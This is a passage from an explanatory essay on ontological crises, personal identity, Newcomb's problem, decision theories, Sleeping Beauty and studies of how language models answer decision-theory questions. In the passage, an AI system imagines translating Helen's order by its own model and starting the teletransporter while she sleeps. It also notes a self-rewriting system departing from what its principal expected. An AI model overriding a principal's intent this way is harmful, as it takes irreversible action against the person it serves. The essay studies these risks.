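| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates well because the new corridor also has a right end. The other goal is more like Helen's. In the old corridor, the third square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, these descriptions fit different squares. The method sends the agent to square 4, one step from the right end. If the programmer chose the third square because it was two steps from the left end, perhaps to keep the agent near a door, this is the wrong square. The map depends only on how the two models are built, so it doesn't reflect why the programmer wanted the agent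 to stand there.

De Blanc presents the method as a first step. It works only for a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. His program found several solutions, depending on where it started, and he reported the best of ten runs. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their understanding of the world changes.

### Do people have the same crisis?

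Wei Dai took up this suggestion in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012). He imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house and models the world as everyday objects such as coins and carpets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The robot's goals refer to objects that are no longer in the model, so it crashes.

He argues that people's goals also refer to an everyday model that divides the world into oneself, other people and matter. In this model, pain is like a label attached to a person, and being selfish means giving special treatment to whatever carries the label "self". Physics contains no such labels, but people keep functioning when they learn it because they keep the everyday model and use physics only for particular problems. A commenter under the post gives the example that people can still eat apples easily after learning that apples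 are made of atoms.

Wei Dai thinks this arrangement is clever but doubts that it would still work if people had vast numbers of copies or merged into group minds. Helen's machine already causes problems for it. Even a milder change of view can be hard on people. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their goals. Wei Dai thinks this is a mild case at most, because the former believer still has a self, other people and matter to care about.

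He also raises the possibility that no good translation exists. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and would accept only a principled translation, but evolution put our everyday model together piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to convert it. A commenter thinks the problem is instead that too many translations would fit. Another points out that learning that something doesn't exist is much harder to deal with than learning that it is made of smaller parts. Helen can go on caring about her body after she learns that it consists of particles, but she can't go on caring about her soul if she learns that she has none.

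### A donor who values consciousness

Samuel tells the AI that manages his money to spend it on protecting conscious creatures. By "conscious" he means having an inner feel that no description of a creature's brain or behaviour could capture. Illusionists, such as the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, hold that nothing has this property. They think people are so sure they have it because brains represent themselves as having it.

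If illusionists are right, Samuel is using a category that nothing belongs to, which is a different mistake from misclassifying salmon, as Ruth may have done. If the system took him literally, it would conclude that no creature qualifies, including Samuel, and would leave the money in the bank. He would be horrified, because even on the illusionist view, people and dogs get hurt, try to escape, and cry out. Illusionists deny only that these states have the extra property.

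He could instead protect creatures that have states they try hard to end, or only those that represent their own mental states to themselves. Bees might fit the first description but not the second. He couldn't work out which description to use from the facts about bees, but he might from his reasons for caring about consciousness. If he has always been moved by animals in distress, without wondering whether they could reflect on it, he has a reason to prefer the broader description.

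Many philosophers think illusionism is absurd, since nothing seems more certain to someone in pain than how the pain feels. If they are right, Samuel's concept may not be confused.

### What philosophers say about the machine

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports what professional philosophers think about these questions. In October and November 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take an online survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. They invited regular faculty in philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries, and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Everyone received 40 main questions and 10 chosen at random from another 60, and could also answer the rest. Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it, combine answers, or write in their own. They could also say that a question was too unclear or that there was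 no fact of the matter.

| Question | Respondents | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter that uses new matter | 1,575 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Replacing the brain with a digital emulation | 1,016 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The psychological view of personal identity was the most popular (43.7%), ahead of the biological view (19.1%) and the view that identity is a further fact (14.9%). According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online commentary, only 5% of respondents called the question about emulation too unclear to answer, and only 4% said there was no fact of the matter. Illusionism was not among the options, but 4.5% favoured eliminativism about consciousness, a closely related view, and 29.8% denied that there is a "hard problem" of explaining consciousness.

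This disagreement doesn't show which answer about the teletransporter is right, or that there is no right answer. Philosophers also disagree about God and how to interpret quantum mechanics, and few people conclude that those questions have no right answer. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and they don't offer their results as a guide to it. Their sample also leans towards the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking philosophy, although correcting for gender and specialism moved the teletransporter figures by less than two percentage points.

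We can't tell from the survey how much of the disagreement is real. If some respondents took "survival" to mean that the body lives on, and others that the mind does, they may have given opposite answers without disagreeing about anything. Bourget and Chalmers concede in *Editors' thoughts* that many of their answer options were neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

The results show that people who understand the word and know how the machine works can still answer differently after years of training in philosophy. More time doesn't seem to bring much agreement. Among comparable departments, 36.2% chose survival in 2009 and 36.0% in 2020. Helen's AI system therefore can't assume that all sensible people would agree, and it has good reason not to destroy her body based on its own view.

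### May Helen simply choose a new concept?

An anti-realist can accept that Helen's concept is defective and still deny that she risks a serious mistake, because she can replace it. If she decides to count herself as surviving whenever someone with her memories and character lives on, however many such people there are, no fact about the universe makes her decision incorrect.

Parfit recommends something similar. He thinks that psychological continuity matters in survival, not identity, and that being destroyed and copied is about as good as ordinary survival, even for the traveller with the damaged heart. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain his reasoning with an analogy. Losing your eyes would not be so bad if something else let you see equally well, because only the effect matters. But according to the notes, causes can matter too. For example, we care whether someone says a kind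 thing out of love or just to avoid hurting our feelings, even if the words are the same.

*You Survive Teletransportation* argues that using the machine is not relevantly different from surviving in the ordinary way, but adds that we may therefore have little self-interested reason to care about either. So Helen could also respond by caring less about survival of any kind.

The anti-realist is right that Helen may choose among these options, but she may choose without noticing. If everyone at the station calls the machine "the shuttle", she may get into it as she would a bus, and never ask whether she cares about the brain she is about to lose. The AI system could also make the choice for her. If it translated her order by finding the closest match in its own model, as de Blanc's program does, it might start the machine while she slept. Nobody would complain, because the copy would be grateful.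 Habits of thought like this may also spread. Kulveit (2025), in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, worries that people are shaping AI systems to share a narrow human idea of the self that such systems don't need.

Helen may also realize that she is choosing a concept, but pick one that her other values reject. She can test it on other cases, as Giovanni tested his suggestions about the pond. Suppose a machine replaced her daughter with an exact copy one night, and nobody could tell. If Helen would still grieve for the first girl, she doesn't think a copy is as good as the original, and she should ask why she would make an exception of herself. Or suppose the scanner has left Helen unharmed, someone repairs the leak, and the copy on Earth is already awake. If all that matters is that a person with her memories and character lives on, the system could let Helen die painlessly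 and still carry out her order. If she finds this outrageous, she wants more than her new concept covers.

Some of her other values may give her reason to use the machine. If she wants to live mainly so that her daughter has a mother and her research gets finished, a copy could achieve both. After considering many such cases, she may find that two concepts fit everything else she cares about equally well. Her values are then under-defined, and she makes no mistake by choosing either concept. But she needs time to find this out, and the system could have raised these cases on her first day, when she gave the order and the station still had plenty of air.

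## Newcomb's problem: choosing a decision theory

A person can have true beliefs, consistent preferences and clear concepts, and still not know how to turn them into a choice. Suppose Ines is offered two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take only the opaque box or both. Yesterday a predictor studied her. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. Ines knows all this, and she knows that the predictor has been right about 99% of the people who took one box and 99% of the people who took both. She wants as much money as possible.

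This is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts Nozick's argument that there are two seemingly valid ways to reason about it.

### Two ways to count the money

Ines can treat her choice as evidence about what the predictor did. The predictor has probably filled the opaque box if she takes only that box, and has probably left it empty if she takes both.

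| Choice | If the opaque box is full | If it is empty | Chance that it is full, given the choice | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | 99% | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | 1% | $11,000 |

By this reasoning, she should take one box.

But the predictor has already gone home, and nothing Ines does now can change what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. If she thinks, before choosing, that the chance it is full is *q*, then taking only the opaque box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would tell her to take both, whether it was full or empty.

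People who take one box usually point out that they end up rich. People who take both reply that the predictor rewards the kind of person who takes one box, and that someone who finds the opaque box empty could not have got $1 million by leaving the $1,000 behind.

The puzzle doesn't need a brilliant predictor. If the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever choice Ines makes, evidential reasoning favours one box when

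*p* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

which is true when *p* is above 50.05%. A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. The threshold depends on the sums, and would rise to 95% if the transparent box held $900,000. The causal argument gives the same answer at every level of accuracy.

People disagree about whether anyone could face this problem in reality. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) looks for concrete situations in which someone would face it, and notes that the chooser in the standard version is not an AI. An AI would be much easier to predict, because a predictor could run a copy of it in advance.

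### Three theories

Ben Garfinkel's *Realism and Rationality* (2019), a post by a researcher in AI governance, defines the two oldest decision theories roughly as follows:

- On causal decision theory, you should take the action that would cause the largest expected increase in value.
- On evidential decision theory, you should take the action that would let you rationally expect the most value once you had taken it.

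Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third theory, functional decision theory. On this theory, you should choose the output of your decision procedure that would have the best results, given that the same procedure may operate in more than one place. If the predictor worked out what Ines would do by modelling how she thinks, her way of thinking determines both the prediction and her choice, so she should take one box.

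Evidential and functional decision theory lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem but to different choices in a variant from *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023). Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that Ines would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. If she sees the million, her choice can't give her any more evidence about whether it is there, so she should take both boxes according to standard evidential decision theory. According to functional decision theory, she should take only the box with the million, because if her decision procedure led her to take both, that box would probably be empty.

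Another standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Ines and her copy each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. A player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two, while defecting changes neither score. So each gets one point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. Ines does better by defecting whatever her copy does, so on causal decision theory she should defect. But her copy will almost certainly do whatever she does, so the other two theories recommend cooperating.

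### Is there a fact about which theory is right?

Philosophers are divided about Newcomb's problem, with more favoring two-boxing than one-boxing in Bourget and Chalmers's survey. A 2013 survey of LessWrong users found one-boxing about nine times as popular as two-boxing. If no normative facts exist, it isn't clear what these people disagree about. Garfinkel was puzzled that many people around LessWrong called themselves anti-realists but searched for the correct decision theory. He argued that if nobody ever objectively *should* do anything, no decision theory is correct, and the search is like an atheist's keen interest in which god is the true one.

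In the discussion below his post, he asked three questions about Newcomb's problem. Applied to Ines, they are:

1. How much will she most likely get, given that she takes one box? (A million dollars.)
2. With the contents of the boxes held fixed, would she get more by taking both? (Yes.)
3. Would she get more if she had been born someone who takes both? (No.)

Supporters of every theory give the same answers. If Ines knows these answers and there are no further facts about what she should do, there seems to be nothing left for anyone to be right or wrong about.

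Asking which theory makes people win doesn't single one out. Garfinkel imagines someone who pays a dollar for a one-in-a-billion chance of slightly more than a billion dollars. This maximizes expected winnings, but the person will almost certainly lose the dollar. The result also depends on what we compare. In the game against a copy, if we imagine changing only one player from a cooperator to a defector, that player's score rises from one to two, but if we imagine changing both, it falls to zero. For the same reason, Garfinkel doubts that functional decision theory performs best in all "fair" problems. He quotes the philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill, who think the theory's supporters have no neutral way to say which problems are fair.

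Wei Dai replied that Garfinkel had conflated two views. Dai more often meets people who deny objective moral facts but believe in facts about rationality, a combination that several positions in Dai's own list allow. Garfinkel answered that the usual objections to moral facts also apply to facts about rationality. If it is mysterious how the universe could contain a fact that everyone ought to be kind, and how we could detect it, the same is true of a fact that everyone ought to take one box. This is a good answer to people who reject moral facts because such facts would be strange, but others reject them for different reasons, such as the depth of moral disagreement.

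Another commenter thought that claims about rationality are ordinary factual claims about how to reach a goal. "If you want to get to the bakery, turn left" doesn't require any mysterious normative fact. This works for the bakery because everyone agrees on what it means for a turn to get you there. It doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, where "if you want money, take one box" is true if it means that people who take one box can be expected to end up with more money, but false if it means that taking one box causes them to have more.

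A third commenter, an anti-realist, saw decision theory as a way to separate the different roles that causation plays in what we care about, and thought people could make progress on that without declaring any theory correct. On this view, Ines has to decide which of the three questions her choices should answer. If her other values don't settle it either, her values are under-defined on this point, and she makes no mistake whichever way she chooses.

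### Misjudging how choices are connected

Even if the choice of theory is up to Ines, she can misapply the one she chooses. Evidential decision theory depends on what her action is evidence for, which people easily get wrong. Suppose 99 out of 100 people take one box, and the predictor predicts one box for everybody. It is right 99% of the time, but it also fills the box for the few who take both, and they leave with $1,001,000. If Ines hears only that the predictor is 99% accurate and takes one box, she loses $1,000 by evidential decision theory's own standard.

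She can also mistake a correlation in a population for one that applies to her. In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smokers get cancer more often, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend not smoking, even though abstaining doesn't prevent cancer. Many of its supporters reply with the tickle defence. If the gene works by producing an urge to smoke, someone who has noticed the urge already has evidence that they carry the gene, and smoking gives them no further evidence.

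Even a correct number can mislead. Suppose someone tells Ines that another player in the prisoner's dilemma is "70% similar" to her. This could mean two things:

- Whatever she does, there is a 70% chance that the other player does the same and a 30% chance that they do the opposite. Cooperating is then worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 points, and defecting is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.
- There is a 70% chance that the other player mirrors her and a 30% chance that they defect regardless. Cooperating is still worth 0.4 points, but defecting is worth nothing.

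Evidential decision theory recommends defecting on the first reading and cooperating on the second. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave AI models similarity scores like this one and found both readings in the models' written reasoning, though the second was more common.

### A theory that recommends its own replacement

Now suppose that Ines accepts causal decision theory and is building an AI system that will face a hundred Newcomb problems for her. The predictors will study the finished system. She can expect $99 million if it always takes one box and $1.1 million if it always takes both. Her design will affect what the predictors put in the boxes, so even by causal decision theory, she should build a system that takes one box.

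This doesn't refute the theory. Garfinkel thinks causal decision theorists know this, and borrows MacAskill's distinction between a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, and a decision procedure, which someone follows to choose. A criterion can recommend a procedure that never refers to it. But Ines would make a $97.9 million mistake, by her own theory's standards, if she assumed that the right criterion must also be the right procedure.

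A system that followed causal decision theory and could rewrite itself would have the same reason to change. It would rewrite itself to take one box whenever the predictor studied it after the change. If the predictor had studied it before the change, it would still take both boxes, because nothing it did later could affect that prediction. A principal who expected the system to keep applying causal decision theory to every choice would not get what they had asked for.

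### Endorsing a theory without knowing its verdicts

Ines might instead choose evidential decision theory because people who take one box get rich. She has been worrying that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, when a letter arrives from an honest and almost perfect predictor. The predictor explains that it wrote only because either her house is sound and she will send it $1,000, or her house has termites and she won't.

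Given the letter, paying would be excellent evidence that the house is sound, so on evidential decision theory she should pay. But paying doesn't remove termites. People who would pay have termites just as often as people who wouldn't, and they also lose $1,000 when they get the letter. On the other two theories, she should ignore the letter.

| Situation | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
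| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Transparent boxes, million visible | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Letter about termites | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

If the letter makes Ines want to drop evidential decision theory, she endorsed it without knowing what she was agreeing to. Functional decision theory gives the answer she wants about the letter, but she might balk at its verdict that she should leave $1,000 behind even when she can already see the million. She needs to see these verdicts before she decides whether to accept that one, look for another theory, or conclude that no simple theory fits what she cares about.

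### Committing too early

Some commitments are useful only if made early. If Ines can bind herself before the predictor studies her, all three theories recommend that she commit to taking one box. This can cost her at most $1,000.

Binding a powerful AI system to evidential decision theory for all its future decisions is much riskier. Ines would also commit it to paying every sender of such letters, and to following the theory in situations nobody has thought of. If she later found that she had misjudged a correlation, or had never really accepted one of the verdicts, she could no longer act on the discovery. Waiting is risky too, since a predictor might study the system tomorrow, but Ines can usually avoid that risk with a promise about one kind of case and leave the choice of theory open.

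### How the stakes grow

Someone who can't decide between theories might hedge. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues consider an altruist who is unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is right. They argue that she should follow the evidential theory even if she thinks the causal one is significantly more likely, because more is at stake if the evidential theory is right.

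Suppose the transparent box holds medicine for one person, the opaque box holds medicine for ten people or none, and the predictor is almost never wrong. Under evidential decision theory, taking only the opaque box saves about nine more people than taking both. Under causal decision theory, taking both saves one more. If Ines gives the evidential theory a 10% chance of being right and the causal theory 90%, the expected gains balance, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1.

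Now suppose that 1,000 people, including Ines, face boxes like these, and that they think so much alike that they will all make the same choice. On evidential decision theory, her taking one box is evidence that they all do, so about 9,000 lives are at stake. On causal decision theory, only one life is at stake, because she can't influence the others. Taking one box is now the better bet if she gives evidential decision theory more than a 1 in 9,001 chance (about 0.011%). The argument works only if Ines is altruistic, because a selfish person wouldn't care about medicine in other people's boxes.

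The number of people who think alike could be enormous. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, assumes that we live in a very large universe or multiverse. If so, some distant civilizations probably contain beings who reason about such problems as we do. We can never contact them, and neither side needs to check what the other does. But if we give some weight to their values, they are more likely to give some weight to ours, just as cooperating with a copy makes it more likely that the copy cooperates. Oesterheld's *Invitation to comment on a draft* adds that those we help need not be able to help us, because helping them is evidence that others in a similar position, who can help us, will do so.

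The size of these stakes depends on a correlation that nobody can test, so misjudging it would be a very large mistake. If as many distant beings tended to do the opposite of what we do as tended to do the same, the effects would cancel out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists later work, including papers on whether human choices are analogous to those of AI systems, and on when evidential decision theory recommends looking for evidence about correlations. The Center no longer treats the subject as a priority.

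A problem with the wager is that if a 0.02% chance that a theory is right can decide what Ines does, anyone can sway her by inventing a theory with higher stakes. MacAskill and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the probabilities of the two theories are not very different. But anyone who accepts this limit still has to say how large a difference is too large.

### Hedging without a fact to hedge about

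The wager requires Ines to assign a probability to each theory being right. According to Garfinkel, a committed anti-realist can't be uncertain in this way, because there is nothing to be uncertain about. He mentions that the philosopher Andrew Sepielli tried to find a substitute for this uncertainty in people's attitudes. On Sepielli's account, strongly favouring a little blame for an act takes the place of being confident that the act is a little wrong. Garfinkel objects that degrees of favour don't seem to obey the rules of probability.

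Few people are completely certain of anti-realism, though. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 1% chance that some decision theory is objectively right, and a 10% chance that it would then be the evidential one. She wants the sick to recover whether or not there are facts about rational choice, so she shouldn't bet only on that 1%. Carlsmith discusses a similar wager, in which people act as if there were objective values because nothing would matter otherwise. He doubts that nothing would matter, and asks the wager's defenders to work out which bets they would really accept. Suppose that, without facts about rational choice, Ines cares only about what her choice causes. With one pair of boxes, evidential decision theory contributes 0.001 × 9 = 0.009 lives in favour of taking one box, against 0.999 for taking both. With 1,000 people who think alike, it contributes 9 lives, which is enough to favour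 taking one box.

An anti-realist can also be unsure which decision theory she would endorse after careful thought. That is a question about her own psychology, so she can assign probabilities to the answers and hedge as she would with any other uncertain fact.

But she may already know that careful thought would leave her caring both about what she causes and about what her choice is evidence for. She then needs weights rather than probabilities. Giving evidence a weight of 0.1 produces the same sums as a 10% probability did, but she could limit how much evidence about distant strangers counts, however many lives are at stake. If that limit fits her other values, the wager doesn't show that she is mistaken. As the anti-realist commenter on Garfinkel's post pointed out, people in this position can't treat uncertainty as a safe default, because how much to value further reflection is also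 up to them.

### How AI models answer

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of Newcomb-like questions in December 2024. According to *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, they found that language models that were better at reasoning about decision theory and more capable in general were more likely to take one box. In the post's own tests of models from early 2026, every model took one box.

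The current dataset, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to the research group Epoch AI. Of these, 407 have correct answers, and random guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no objectively correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 correctly. A model this good could work out a theory's verdicts for Ines before she endorses it.

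Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. Better reasoning might lead models towards that theory, but they could also have absorbed the opinion from their training data. The attitude questions are also imperfect measures. *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card* includes a question about whether an assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that the program will produce an agent inclined towards causal decision theory. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as a "causal" answer, though someone who rejects causal decision theory could also answer no. Emery Cooper, who helped to build the benchmark, found another question, resembling the smoking example, on which the model chose the equivalent of not smoking. She thinks evidential decision theory, with the tickle defence, and functional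 decision theory both recommend the equivalent of smoking.

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, ten times in each condition. When the researchers didn't mention how similar the other player was, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When they gave the models a similarity score, six went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with the change coming mostly between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, and never at 100%.

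The researchers then told five of the models where the score came from. Whether the source was a test of moral reasoning or of everyday interests made little difference. Some models cooperated even when the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which don't predict how another player will choose. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognized such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. A principal who let one of these models negotiate could lose money because the model acted on a correlation that didn't exist, whichever decision theory the principal preferred.

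A model's attitudes can also change as a side effect of training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 repeatedly played against copies of itself for the same points as in Ines's game. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 attempts, scored each by its choice's average points against the others, and reinforced those above the group's average. If eight attempts cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator scores about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, although every attempt would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected.

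After 70 rounds, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to choose causal decision theory when asked directly which theory is correct. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. The experiment used a much simpler setting than developers are likely to use, so it shows only that such a shift is possible.

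Kimi's new attitude also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in a prisoner's dilemma, the model answered yes 0 times out of 20 before training and 18 times out of 20 afterwards. It never answered yes, before or after training, when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game. If Ines asked such a model which theory to adopt, its answer might reflect how its developers had scored its games or how she had phrased the question. She would do better to ask what each theory recommends in the cases she expects to face, because she can check those answers herself.

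## Sleeping Beauty: reasoning about one's own place in the world

Ines knew where she was and what day it was when she chose between her boxes, but a person can know how the world works and still be unsure where in it they are. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty, which the philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2000. On Sunday, researchers explain the following experiment to Beauty and put her to sleep. They will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they will wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug will make her forget the first waking before the second. All the wakings feel the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin lands heads?

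Philosophers who answer one half are called halfers, and those who answer one third are called thirders. The same disagreement affects how likely we should think it is that the universe is enormous or that humanity will soon die out, so it could change how a powerful principal uses its resources.

### One half or one third?

Briggs (2009) sets out both arguments in "Putting a Value on Beauty", a chapter of *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*. The philosopher David Lewis argued that when Beauty wakes up, she should still give heads a probability of one half. That was the right probability on Sunday, and she already knew then that she would wake up whatever happened, so she learns nothing new about the coin by waking up.

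Elga's argument for one third goes roughly as follows:

1. If the coin lands tails, Beauty can't tell the Monday waking from the Tuesday one, and both happen in the same world. She should think them equally likely.
2. Suppose someone tells her that it is Monday. The researchers don't need to toss the coin until that evening, so she should now give heads one half. Before she heard this, then, "Monday and heads" must have been as likely as "Monday and tails".
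3. All three possible wakings are therefore equally likely, and only one of them goes with heads.

| Possible waking | Halfer (Lewis) | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tuesday, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Lewis's answer has an odd consequence. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday and raises her probability for heads to 2/3, although the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. Other halfers avoid this by separating beliefs about the world from beliefs about one's place in it. On their view, learning the day gives Beauty no evidence about the coin, so her probability for heads stays at 1/2.

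### Counting observers

Each answer follows from a general rule. Under the self-sampling assumption, you give each possible world its ordinary probability and reason as if someone had picked you at random from the observers who exist in that world. So Beauty gives heads and tails one half each, and divides the half for tails between its two wakings.

Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the observers who might exist. So you multiply the ordinary probability of each world by the number of observers in it who could be you. For Beauty, heads gets 1/2 × 1 and tails gets 1/2 × 2, so tails is twice as likely as heads.

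The self-sampling assumption applies only once you have chosen a reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. If Beauty counts only her own wakings, she gives heads one half. Suppose she also counts 100 people outside the experiment. Her chance of finding herself in it is then 1 in 101 if the coin lands heads and 2 in 102 if it lands tails. Finding herself there is now evidence for tails, and her probability for heads falls to about 34%. The coin is the same in both cases, and it is hard to say what would make one reference class correct.

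### From probabilities to prices

If someone repeats the experiment 1,000 times, about 500 tosses will land heads, and Beauty will wake about 1,500 times. Heads comes up in about half of the experiments, but only about a third of the wakings follow heads. Halfers and thirders agree on all these numbers, so it isn't clear what further fact they disagree about.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, concludes that probability is the wrong tool for this problem. His theory addresses what Beauty should do instead of what she should believe. It uses only assumptions that both sides accept: the coin is fair, Beauty has certain preferences, and she will make the same choice at every waking because nothing distinguishes one waking from another.

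Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands tails. To find the most she should pay, Armstrong has her decide on Sunday, when nobody disputes the probabilities, and assumes she can commit her later selves to a price *x*.

First suppose that she gives all her winnings to a charity. If the coin lands tails, she buys two tickets and the charity gets both profits, so she adds up the results of her wakings:

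1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) + 1/2 × (−*x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

This is positive when *x* is below 2/3, so she should pay up to about 67 cents.

Now suppose that her waking selves spend their own money on dinner, and she thinks of them as different people because they won't remember each other. She wants them to be as well off as possible on average. Two selves who each gain 25 cents are then no better than one who does, and the sum becomes:

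1/2 × (1 − *x*) + 1/2 × (−*x*) = 1/2 − *x*

She should pay up to 50 cents.

The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer because they care about different things, much as some people judge populations by total welfare and others by average welfare. They needn't disagree about the coin. This suits someone who thinks there is no fact about the probability, because Beauty can work out what to pay for a bet from the fairness of the coin and her own values, without needing any further fact.

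She can still get the price wrong. If she gives her winnings to charity and refuses tickets at 60 cents because "it's a fair coin", the charity misses an expected gain of 10 cents per experiment. Her refusal would make sense if she cared about averages, but she cares about how much the charity receives in total.

Armstrong extends the theory to cases with no Sunday, where nobody existed beforehand to make a commitment. In one such case, a machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Armstrong assumes that how a problem came about doesn't matter if the choices, probabilities and results are the same, so these people should pay what Beauty would have committed to paying.

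Beauty still has to choose a reference class, but the choice now expresses a value, whom she cares about, so she doesn't have to find out which class is correct. For example, if she wants to raise average welfare among her waking selves and 100 other people, she should pay up to about 66 cents.

Selfish people are harder to advise because "I want the money for myself", like Helen's order to keep her alive, has no single meaning once there are copies. Suppose the machine makes either Beauty or Snow White on heads, and both of them on tails. On tails, a selfish Beauty cares only about herself. If she also cares about whoever is made on heads, because that person would be exactly like her, she should pay up to 50 cents. If she cares about the person made on heads only when it is physically Beauty, she should pay up to 67 cents.

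Armstrong claims only that his decision theory brings certain gains, not that it is ideal. He proposes that people who aren't identical look for an assumption about how their choices are linked that comes true if they all believe it. Two people in the same position who share the same expectation will choose alike, so expecting to choose alike comes true and expecting to choose differently doesn't. He leaves open how people with different interests should divide the gains from such an assumption.

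### Counting the same waking twice

Someone who treats the probability as a free choice may think that any answer is safe. But suppose Beauty gives her winnings to charity, chooses to be a thirder, and also follows evidential decision theory, which tells her to count her choice as evidence of what will happen. Since she chooses alike at every waking, buying a ticket is evidence that she buys two if the coin lands tails. She therefore works out the value of buying as:

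2/3 × 2(1 − *x*) + 1/3 × (−*x*) = 4/3 − 5*x*/3

This is positive when *x* is below 4/5, so she will pay up to 80 cents. At 75 cents, she expects to gain about 8 cents. But when she considers the experiment as a whole on Sunday, the result is:

1/2 × 2(1 − 0.75) + 1/2 × (−0.75) = −0.125

She loses 12.5 cents per experiment on average. Over 1,000 experiments, she would buy about 1,500 tickets for $1,125 and win $1,000.

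Beauty mistakenly counts the second waking twice, once when she raises the probability of tails from 1/2 to 2/3, and again when she doubles what she stands to win on tails. Either step alone would be harmless. We can see the mistake without knowing the true probability of tails, or even believing that there is a true probability. On Sunday, Beauty accepts that the coin is fair and wants the charity to get more money, but her policy predictably gives it less.

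The opposite error is to leave out the second waking. A halfer who follows causal decision theory, and so counts only what her present choice causes, will pay at most 50 cents. The table shows the highest price, in cents, that Beauty will pay under each combination. A causal Beauty who cares about averages counts a ticket on tails for half as much, because it affects only one of two wakings.

| Probability of heads and decision theory | If she adds up results | If she averages them |
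|---|---|---|
| Best policy, seen from Sunday | 67 | 50 |
| One half, causal | 50 | 33 |
| One third, causal | 67 | 50 |
| One half, evidential | 67 | 50 |
| One third, evidential | 80 | 67 |

So thirders should be causal decision theorists and halfers should be evidential ones. Briggs proved a stronger version of this with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. An evidential thirder will accept both of these bets if they come with a tiny bonus:

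| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | win $15 | lose $15 |
| Bet at each waking | lose $20 | win $5 |
| Total | lose $5 | lose $5 |

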